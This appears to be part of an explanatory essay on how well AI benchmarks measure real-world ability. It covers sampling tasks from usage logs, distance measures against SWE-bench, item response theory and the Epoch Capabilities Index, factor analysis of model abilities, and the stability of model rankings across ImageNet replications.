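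The team then chose 300 candidates with the same mix of labels as the 14,603 requests. Each category received a quota equal to its share of the requests multiplied by 300. Bug fixing, for example, had 1,046 requests, or 7.2 percent, which gave it a quota of 21.5. The team rounded the quotas down and gave the remaining places to the categories with the largest leftover fractions.

Because every request counts towards a quota on all six axes at once, filling one quota can upset another. The team handled this with a greedy rule, meaning one that takes the best available option at each step without planning ahead. Before each choice, a program gives every remaining request $\tau$ a score:

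$$\text{Deficit}(\tau) = \sum_{a} \frac{\max(t_{a} - c_{a},\, 0)}{\max(t_{a},\, 1)}$$

Here $a$ runs over the six axes, $t_a$ is the quota for the request's category on that axis, and $c_a$ is the number of requests already chosen from that category. Each term is the fraction of the quota still to fill. Suppose a request is a bug fix from a designer. Bug fixes have 10 of 20 places filled, designers have none of 3 filled, and the request's other four categories are full. Its score is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The program picks the request with the highest score, updates the counts and repeats until it has 300 requests.

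The team then reduced the 300 candidate requests to 129. A language model voted five times on whether to keep each one, and people settled the close cases. To stay in, a request had to be clear, substantial and different from the others, and the team had to be able to recreate its files and software. The team used a second greedy step during these cuts to try to preserve the mix of labels.

### Rebuilding the user's files

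A request such as "fix the login page" means nothing without the user's project. The log recorded only the original agent's actions and their results, so AI agents had to reconstruct the project. They restored file contents that appeared in the log, downloaded public data where they could, and wrote plausible versions of whatever was still missing. They also had to keep the original agent's solution out of the starting files. The order of events helped them identify the starting software, since a program that ran before anyone installed it must have been there from the start.

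To check a reconstruction, the system repeats the recorded actions in order and compares each outcome with the original. An AI judge scores each match from 0 to 1, and the average is the replay score. Low scores point to files or software that need repair, and the system usually has three attempts before a person checks the result. In a trial, the team rebuilt and scored 132 of 143 cases, with an average replay score of 0.92. In a separate check of recovered files, human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 reconstructions.

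Replay is a sensible test, but it repeats only the steps the original agent took. A different model might try to open a file that the original agent never used, and that file may be missing or partly invented. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks lacked core files even after human checks.

Scoring is harder still, because there are many acceptable ways to build a web page. An AI judge grades each result on 11 qualities, including whether the program runs and how easy it is to use. The team compared the judge with two human annotators on 56 pieces of work. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the humans averaged 0.34 with each other, and the judge averaged 0.14 with them. The judge did much better on the simpler question of whether a quality was at least partly adequate, matching the final human verdict 93 percent of the time, about as often as the individual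 annotators did. So Trace2Eval can probably separate working software from broken software, but even with realistic tasks, the small differences it finds between good models are less reliable.

### Measuring the distance between a benchmark and real use

Shi and colleagues also measured how closely different benchmarks match the requests in their log. They used total variation distance, which compares the share of items in each category. If $p_v$ is the share of category $v$ in the target and $q_v$ is its share in the benchmark, the distance is

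$$TV = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} |p_v - q_v|$$

The distance runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no category in common. It equals the fraction of the benchmark's items that would have to change category to match the target. A benchmark with equal numbers of tidy, photographed and faulty expense claims is at a distance of 0.27 from the real mix of 20, 20 and 60 percent. The original typed problems, which are all tidy, are at a distance of 0.80.

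The team compared their 300 candidates with 1,531 tasks pooled from three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model repairs reported faults in public software projects.

| Axis | Pooled SWE-bench | 300 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Task type, broad | 0.724 | 0.012 |
| Task type, detailed | 0.788 | 0.019 |
| Setting | 0.572 | 0.022 |
| Technical field, broad | 0.229 | 0.007 |
| Technical field, detailed | 0.532 | 0.023 |
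| User's role | 0.249 | 0.006 |

The candidates are far closer than SWE-bench on every axis, as they should be, because the greedy rule chose them to match these same labels. Their low distances show that the rule worked. The new finding comes from the SWE-bench distances, which show that a test of software repair differs a great deal from what this service's users ask for.

The distance of 0.724 in the first row includes requests without a task label. Only 7,590 of the 14,603 logged requests fitted one of the task types, and the calculation treats the other 7,013 as a category of their own. Every SWE-bench task counts as programming, which makes up 27.6 percent of all requests, so the distance is 1 − 0.276 = 0.724. Among labelled requests alone, programming makes up 53.1 percent, and the distance would be 0.47.

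There is a good case for including the unlabelled requests, because they make up nearly half of what users asked for. But some of them may mix programming with other work. If all of them did, the distance would be only 0.24, so the true mismatch on this axis lies somewhere between 0.24 and 0.72. The unlabelled requests matter less to the comparison for bug fixing, which makes up 67.4 percent of SWE-bench but only 13.8 percent of labelled requests and 7.2 percent of all requests.

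The small distances apply only to the 300 candidates, 171 of which the team later removed. The final 129 tasks may match the log less well, even though the second greedy step was meant to prevent this.

The quotas also match each axis separately, which does not guarantee the right combinations. If half the requests in a log come from developers fixing bugs and half from analysts drawing charts, a benchmark split evenly between analysts fixing bugs and developers drawing charts would have a distance of zero on both axes but contain neither kind of request found in the log. Matching every combination is impractical, since the four most detailed axes alone allow almost 1.5 million. A large random sample would reproduce the common combinations without a list, which is one reason to prefer it when the budget allows.

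Finally, the admission rules removed trivial edits, simple lookups and requests that depended on private systems, so the 129 tasks represent the more substantial and self-contained part of the log. That may be the right choice for telling strong models apart, though it may also distort the measurement. Because of the filtering, a score on these tasks does not estimate how likely a user's next request is to succeed.

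### Reweighting an existing benchmark

A benchmark with the wrong mix can still be useful if it reports results by category. Instead of averaging over all the items, one can average the category scores using the target's shares as weights:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{v} p_v \, s_v$$

where $s_v$ is the model's score in category $v$. Take an invented model that gets 80 percent of bug fixes right and 50 percent of everything else.

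| Mix | Bug fixing | Everything else | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled SWE-bench | 67.4% × 80 | 32.6% × 50 | 70% |
| Labelled requests in the log | 13.8% × 80 | 86.2% × 50 | 54% |

The 16-point drop comes entirely from the weights, since the model and the questions are the same. The same method would let someone reweight GDPval by wages, so that operations managers count for more than concierges, or by whatever else they care about. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that the economy as a whole is the wrong target, and that a test of frontier models should focus on the fields where those models will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Reweighting can show how much a model's score depends on the choice of target, though not which target is right.

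Reweighting can make a score less precise by putting most of the weight on a small part of the benchmark. Only 499 of the 1,531 SWE-bench tasks are not bug fixes, but they carry 86 percent of the weight in the second row. This raises the margin of error from about 2.2 points to 3.8.

A benchmark with no items in some category has a more serious problem. The 54 percent above assumes that the model scores 50 percent on everything except bug fixing. SWE-bench could support that assumption only for other kinds of programming, which make up 39.3 percent of the labelled requests. Another 46.9 percent are not programming, and SWE-bench contains nothing like them. The model's overall score would be 31 percent if it failed all of those and 78 percent if it succeeded at all of them. Reweighting cannot narrow that range, so the only remedy is to add the missing tasks.

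Reweighting also fails when items in the same category are not alike. A typical SWE-bench task starts from a written report of a fault in a public project, and automatic tests check the repair. A user of a coding agent might be working in a private project with no tests and write only that the page is blank. Both count as bug fixing. If our invented model repaired 80 percent of the first sort and 30 percent of the second, its score on the labelled requests would be 47 percent instead of 54, and the category labels would not reveal the error. Finer categories can help, but each contains fewer items. The surest check is to draw some real requests from each category and compare the model's performance on them with its performance on the benchmark's items.

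## View three: infer underlying abilities from many benchmarks

A test drawn from real work can give a good estimate for one job at one time, but it is much less useful for comparing GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, with a model from late 2026. Questions that were hard for GPT-4 are now easy for every leading model, and GPT-4 would score close to zero on many of the questions that still separate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models' scores become too high to distinguish between the models.

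Researchers who hold the third view treat each benchmark as a noisy indicator of an underlying ability, and report an estimate of that ability based on many benchmarks. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that many mathematics benchmarks together can give a better estimate of mathematical ability than any one of them. Every benchmark has its own faults, such as leaked questions or a wrong answer key, but unrelated faults tend to cancel out. If such faults typically push a model's score on each benchmark up or down by 10 points, the average of 25 benchmarks will typically be off by only 2 points. Averaging does not remove a fault that all 25 share, such as a multiple-choice format that lets models guess.

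A plain average also favours models that were evaluated on easier tests. To correct for this, researchers need to estimate how hard each test is.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different exams. In its basic form, the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

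Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is its slope, also called discrimination. For a model with an ability of 2 and an item with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, the exponent is −1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the probability of success is 1/1.37, or 73 percent.

Difficulty is the level of ability at which the chance of success is 50 percent. Discrimination, or slope, is how sharply the item separates test-takers just above that level from those just below it. With a slope of 1, our model has a 73 percent chance of success and a weaker model with an ability of 0 has a 27 percent chance. With a slope of 2, the chances are 88 and 12 percent. An item with a slope of 0 gives every test-taker the same chance, so it can't help measure ability.

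For multiple-choice items, the formula also includes the chance of guessing correctly, because even a very weak test-taker will sometimes do so. With four options, it starts from 25 percent and applies the curve to the remaining 75. With this adjustment, the model with a 73 percent chance has a chance of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80 percent.

Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer estimates them together, adjusting them until the predicted results match the observed ones as closely as possible. Test designers use these estimates to choose informative questions for shorter tests.

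### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, replacing the probability of a correct answer with a model's average score. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests. In the invented example below, both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

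| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | No score | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | No score | 73% | 5 |

We can set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0. The old model scored 50 percent on it, so its ability is also 0. The middle model scored 88 percent, so its ability is 2. The middle model scored 12 percent on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2 units above the model's ability, at 4. The new model scored 73 percent on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 1 unit above that difficulty, at 5.

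The comparison between the old and new models depends entirely on the middle one. If leaked answers had raised the middle model's score on the easy benchmark from 73 to 88 percent, its true ability would be 1, and the new model's would be 4. Real datasets have more such links but many gaps. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

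The scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version of this work, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores all other models relative to those two.

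Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models of nearly equal ability, but only within a narrow range.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method for calculating the index, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026). The method produces a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty, so it can also give the probability that one model is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a new record of 174 for Claude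 Fable 5.2, against 169 for Astra.

A score of 174 means nothing by itself, but the formula can turn the five-point lead into expected scores. On a benchmark where Astra would score 50 percent, Fable 5.2 would score about 60 percent if the benchmark had WeirdML's slope and about 74 percent if it had ARC-AGI's.

Some evidence suggests that the combined ability estimates are more informative than a typical single benchmark. Ho and colleagues compared the estimates with models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The ability estimates explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath explained 97 percent, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and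 a time horizon. Time horizons also come from a set of test tasks, so this comparison cannot show how well the ability estimates predict success in real jobs.

A single number can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, September 2026) put Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A firm choosing a coding assistant by overall score alone would have picked the model that scored lower on software.

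### Factor analysis

Researchers can use factor analysis to find out whether the scores reflect one ability or several. It starts from the correlations between benchmarks and treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors, plus an error that belongs to that benchmark alone:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ lists one model's scores, $f$ lists its abilities and $e$ lists the errors. The table $L$ contains the loadings, which record how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability.

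Suppose three benchmarks depend on a single factor, and their loadings (here, their correlations with the factor) are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so the three pairs have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A researcher sees only these three correlations and has to infer the loadings from them. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of the first benchmark's loading. The factor therefore accounts for 81 percent of the variation in that benchmark's scores, and the other 19 percent is specific to the benchmark or is noise.

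Finding a factor in three benchmarks proves little, because three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations. Nineteen benchmarks have 171 correlations, and a single factor has only 19 loadings to fit them. If one factor fits poorly, the researcher adds more.

In exploratory factor analysis, the computer finds the loadings and the researcher names the factors afterwards. Confirmatory analysis requires the researcher to decide beforehand which benchmarks each factor can affect, so the data can provide evidence against the theory. As Kearns recounts, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used confirmatory analysis on 591 language models. They drew their factors from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben also wants to start from, but could not get an acceptable fit with the abilities they had specified. A model with one broad factor and one narrower factor did fit.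 The broad factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in scores. This is a discouraging first result for Freiesleben's proposal, but it does not rule the proposal out, because the tests came from a leaderboard and were not designed to separate those abilities.

### Ability or size?

Unlike human test-takers, language models can be made bigger. Scaling laws describe how their performance improves with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training data and computing power. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, connected these laws to benchmark scores. Kearns reports that they reduced 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks to three numbers per model, the first of which captured about 80 percent of the variation. They then predicted how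 stronger models would do on complex tasks, using only weaker models' results. These predictions were more accurate than those based on computing power or parameter count.

Kearns argues that factor analysis and the method used by Ruan and colleagues each leave out something the other includes. Factor analysis ignores model size. Bigger models do better on almost every test, so a factor shared by all the scores may be little more than a measure of size. Ruan and colleagues included size but ignored measurement error. They used principal component analysis, which compresses scores into a few numbers without setting aside any variation as specific to one benchmark. If odd wording on one test lowers some models' scores, the method can count that drop as lower general ability.

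Kearns's structured capabilities model includes both size and error:

$$f = w \log n + u, \qquad x' = Lf + e$$

A model's abilities $f$ depend on its number of parameters $n$ and on other influences $u$. Its adjusted scores $x'$ depend on those abilities and on benchmark-specific errors $e$. Kearns adjusted the scores for guessing and for the S-shaped curve of item response theory.

He tested this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. His data covered 4,395 models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. In one set the model must track objects as people swap them, and in another it must spot sarcasm.

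An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, accounting for 72 percent of the variation that the factors explained. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns links the first mainly to counting and simple parsing, the second to reasoning and intuition about meaning, and the third to keeping track of many steps. He concludes that the size of the AI models created the false appearance of a single general factor.

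Kearns's own results give only weak support for that conclusion. He also fitted a factor model that used the S-shaped curve but left out size, and its three largest factors had shares of 41, 37 and 14 percent. So the curve broke up the dominant factor without any information about size. Size also explains 38, 55 and 42 percent of the variation in the new factors, about as much as the 47 percent it explains in the dominant factor. When he removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation between puzzle sets fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

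An ability can be real even if it is closely linked to model size. Vocabulary is a real ability, though older children know more words than younger ones partly because of their age. Size could likewise be one cause of a general ability in language models.

Adding size improved two standard measures that balance a statistical model's fit against its complexity, but the version without size did slightly better on measures of fit alone.

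Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict the highest scores on a puzzle set. He estimated each model's abilities from 18 of the 19 sets and used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the remaining set to learn how those abilities related to scores on it. He then predicted the top 20 percent, and repeated the process for each of the 19 sets.

| Basis for prediction | Average squared error on the top scores |
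|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.47 |
| Number of parameters alone | 3.56 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 sets. This is weak evidence, because a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18 percent of the time. About 70 percent of the difference in average error came from one puzzle set, and Kearns reports that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The table shows a much larger gap between the two methods that use scores and the one that uses only size. Other benchmark scores clearly contain information about a model that its parameter count does not.

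### Can an inferred ability be trusted?

A factor can only summarise the tests that went into it. All of Kearns's puzzles are multiple-choice, and he acknowledges that they are contrived, so his factors may have little bearing on open-ended work. Arbitrary choices can also affect the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their estimates.

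Defenders can reply that different selections of benchmarks give similar results. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and an index built from a different set of benchmarks, across 118 model versions. This is good evidence that the ECI does not depend on a few odd tests, but weaker evidence about work that both indexes leave out. Ho and colleagues think their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and agreement with a similar collection would not show how well models comfort a worried patient.

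Another objection is that a factor need not cause anything. A consumer price index summarises thousands of prices without causing them. Similarly, a general factor might summarise dozens of separate skills that developers tend to improve together. Under Borsboom's account, which requires the attribute to cause the scores, factor analysis alone could not show that a benchmark is valid. Kearns agrees that his results do not establish causes, and suggests that researchers could look for them by altering the internal circuits linked to an ability.

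Someone who only wants a forecast doesn't need to know why benchmark scores correlate, as long as the pattern holds, but a developer who wants to improve a model does. If a single ability produces all the scores, training that strengthens it should raise all of them, but if the factor only summarises separate skills, training one skill may not improve the others.

Even for forecasting, patterns found in today's models may not hold for later ones. If developers start training on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, newer models will score higher on that benchmark than older models of the same general ability. The ECI formula assigns the benchmark only one difficulty, so it will treat part of this improvement as a gain in general ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate some models.

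Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of very new benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first. On very easy benchmarks, models can score exactly 100 percent, which the Bayesian method cannot handle, so Epoch AI enters 99.9 percent instead. On the formula's underlying scale, 99.9 percent is 6.9 divided by the slope above a benchmark's difficulty, compared with 4.6 divided by the slope for 99 percent. Tim H reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the index is sensitive to this choice.

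Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which corrects some of these errors but can also change published scores. A stricter check would estimate every difficulty and slope using only models released before a certain date. Researchers could then place each later model on the scale using half of its benchmark scores and see how well the formula predicts the other half.

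## View four: rely on the ranking of models, not on the score

In the expense example, the model got 80 percent of typed word problems right but only 48 percent of real claims. Suppose a rival model gets 70 percent of the word problems right and 40 percent of real claims. The word problems overstate both models' accuracy on real claims, but a firm that used them to choose between the two would still pick the better one.

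The fourth view, drawn from cases like this, is that scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but the ranking of the models often does. If so, a benchmark can help developers decide which changes to keep even if it represents the target poorly.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, has done most to develop this view. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the usual complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and transfer badly to the real world. In an essay of the same title for the Institute, he accepts all of them. Statisticians advised researchers to lock their test data away, but researchers put it online and tuned their models against it for years. Yet the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs supported steady improvements for nearly a decade. Hardt concludes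 that the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the measurement of any one of them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview from October, quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and reports that he thinks they are broken but fixable.

The founding evidence comes from image recognition, and from models that are now obsolete.

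### Collecting ImageNet a second time

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet has larger pictures in 1,000 classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, so there was good reason to suspect that the models had become tuned to the original test images.

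The team followed the original procedures as closely as it could. For CIFAR-10, it drew on the same larger collection of pictures, and two graduate students did the job of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, it searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures from a similar period, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the images that showed each class. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet set had 10,000.

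Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as these six ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
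| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The new scores rose almost linearly with the original ones. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its original accuracy, minus 20.2 points, so each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, it corresponded to about 1.7. If developers had just been fitting the original test images, later gains should have shrunk on the new images, but they grew. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that would not change the ranking.

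### Why the new images were harder

The workers' choices may help explain the drop. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool and checked by hand that the labels were right.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
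|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| From those that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Choosing different correctly labelled photographs changed accuracy by 14 points, roughly the gap between the least and most accurate networks developed after AlexNet. The first row is puzzling because the original images had an average selection frequency of 71 percent, so the matched set should have been about as easy, but the models still lost almost 12 points on it.

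Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this loss to noise in the matching. Suppose, as an invented example, that clear pictures have a true selection frequency of 80 percent and murky ones 60 percent. The original benchmark's creators had already filtered their pictures, so 90 percent are clear. The new pool comes straight from a photo site, and only 10 percent of it is clear.

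The team shows each picture to ten workers and matches each original that got eight votes with a new picture that also got eight. A clear picture gets exactly eight votes about 30 percent of the time, and a murky one gets eight by luck about 12 percent of the time. Nearly all the originals are clear, so nearly all the originals with eight votes are clear too. But in a pool of 1,000 new pictures, about 30 clear ones and 109 murky ones get eight votes. Both groups have eight votes per picture, but their true selection frequencies average 79 percent for the originals and 64 percent for the replacements.

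Rechecking the existing votes cannot expose the problem, because the team chose the new images to have the same votes as the originals. New workers have to judge both sets. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers per image, and the votes averaged 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones. The new images were therefore harder to recognise, although the earlier votes had made them seem slightly easier. Both averages were higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers more strictly.

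More votes make the matching better. In the invented example, matching on 32 votes out of 40 would cut the difference from 15 points to about 4. Engstrom and colleagues found with the original team's data that matching on five workers' votes instead of ten increased the models' loss of accuracy from 12 points to 14.

After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. So Recht and colleagues were right to suspect that their images were slightly harder.

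This shows how hard it can be to draw a second sample from the same target. The team had the original instructions, the same photo site and the same marketplace for workers, yet its new test still differed from the original enough to move scores by about eight points. The same could happen to someone who writes new mathematics problems and keeps those that ten students found as hard as the old ones. The result also supports relying on rankings, because scores on all three versions of the new test, easy and hard, followed the original scores along a line.

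### A dataset made to be unlike ImageNet

A careful copy of a dataset is a mild test of whether models keep their ranking. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried a harsher test by building a dataset with as little in common with ImageNet as possible except its size. They took 1,000 images for each of 1,000 new classes from a crawl of the web. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, while ImageNot has unrelated classes such as "cleats" and "batter". Software chose each image by comparing its caption with a dictionary definition of the class, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. The datasets differ so much that a network trained to guess which of the two an image came from was right 97 percent of the time.

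They then trained nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, from scratch on ImageNot. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. The best design's accuracy was about 1.5 times AlexNet's on each dataset, and across all nine designs, the ratios to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNot and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.99.

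Salaudeen and Hardt infer that researchers who had competed on ImageNot in the 2010s would have made much the same discoveries. The two authors knew which ranking they hoped to see, so they gave every design the same limited amount of tuning, which made it harder to adjust a design until it reached its expected rank.

The result is striking, but the nine designs were milestones spread over a decade, so their ranking was easier to preserve than that of nine rivals from the same year. When the two researchers retrained these designs on CIFAR-10, many of the best scored too close together to rank. They also acknowledge earlier work in which rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller, older datasets. And because each design was trained on ImageNot's images, the experiment shows only that good designs remain good when retrained. A hospital that buys a finished model and uses it on unfamiliar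 scans is relying on the ranking to hold without retraining.

ImageNot's bad labels did little harm because random label errors can change models' scores without changing their order, which is true of other benchmarks too. Suppose each image needs a yes-or-no answer, 10 percent of the labels are wrong at random, and two models are actually right 90 and 80 percent of the time. The better model will score 82 percent, because it matches 90 percent of the correct labels and makes the same mistake as 10 percent of the wrong ones. The other will score 74 percent, so both scores are too low but the better model still ranks first.

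For the same reason, Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that collecting only one label per item is best for ranking models when annotators are unreliable. With a budget of 3,000 labels, one could label 3,000 images once, or label 1,000 images three times and take the majority answer. If our two models err independently, the first plan gives a measured gap of 8 points with a margin of error of 1.8. The second gives 9.4 points, which is closer to the true gap, but with a margin of 3.1. Extra images are therefore usually more useful than extra labels per image for finding out which model is better, though label accuracy still matters for measuring how often a model is right.

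### When the line holds

*ImageNot* retrained its models on the new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether a finished model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar data, a question that matters more to a buyer. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's score on test images like its training images with its score on images from elsewhere.

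In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a line. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, accuracy on CIFAR-10 explained over 99 percent of the variation in accuracy on several other sets of small pictures. For satellite photographs, with new images from later years, the figure was 98 percent. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar ones, fell on the same line as modern networks.

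Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they do not present it as the true explanation. As in item response theory, each AI model has one level of skill, $s$, and each image has a difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped curve that converts a position on the standard bell curve into a percentage. Take two models with skills of 1 and 2 and a spread of 0.75. On images with an average difficulty of 0, they score 79 and 95 percent. On images with an average difficulty of 0.75, they score 58 and 84 percent. Both scores fall, the order stays the same, and the gap grows from 16 points to 26, much as gaps grew on the new CIFAR-10 images.

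The ranking stays the same here because the new images are harder for every model in the same way. A model with more skill does better on any mix of images, so changing the mix cannot change the ranking. The ranking can change if models have several skills, or if a change in the data lowers some models' scores more than others'.

### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found their clearest counterexample in models that judge whether a tissue slide contains a tumour. The models were tested on slides from a hospital that had contributed no training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that were 95 percent accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance level, to 95 percent on the new slides. Their original scores would have given a hospital almost no help in choosing among them.

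This could happen, for example, if some models learn the shapes of cells while others also use the colour of the stain. If colour happens to correlate with tumours at the familiar hospitals, the models that use it may score slightly higher there and much lower elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. Noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are input details irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to cause this reversal. Shortcuts like stain colour make it more likely.

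Models trained on different data can also fall on different lines. On photographs from wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found one line for models pretrained on ImageNet and another for models trained only on the wildlife photographs. The ranking of two models, one of each kind, might therefore change on new cameras.

Human accuracy also departs from the trend that relates models' scores on the original and new test sets. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had five trained people label the same images as the models. On the 590 object classes, the people were 4 percent ahead of the best model on the original images and 11 percent ahead on Recht and colleagues' new ones. The two test sets therefore give different estimates of how close models were to human accuracy, although they rank the models in nearly the same order.

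So the line is most likely to hold when the models learned from similar data, rely on similar features and face a change that makes the task harder for all of them. Language models often fail the first condition, because developers choose their own training data and seldom disclose it. Hardt concedes in his essay that the familiar stability of rankings does not extend to multi-task benchmarks for language models. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports that even benchmarks of similar skills produce contradictory rankings. Earlier work attributed these contradictions to some models being better prepared for the test task.

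Combining tasks creates another problem, unrelated to training. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, and a leaderboard orders models by their average rank. A leads with 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then someone adds a weak model, C, which comes last on the three tasks A won but places between B and A on the other two. A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, though neither model has changed. Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top models in this way. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this, but the ranking would then depend on the levels of the scores again.

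### What a ranking leaves out

The firm with the expense claims chose the better model, but that model gets more than half of real claims wrong. The ranking could not have shown this. Whether a model is good enough depends on its level of accuracy, which does not carry over from the benchmark to new data. If a company had required 80 percent accuracy on everyday photographs, the best model of 2018 would have passed on the original ImageNet images and failed on the new ones.

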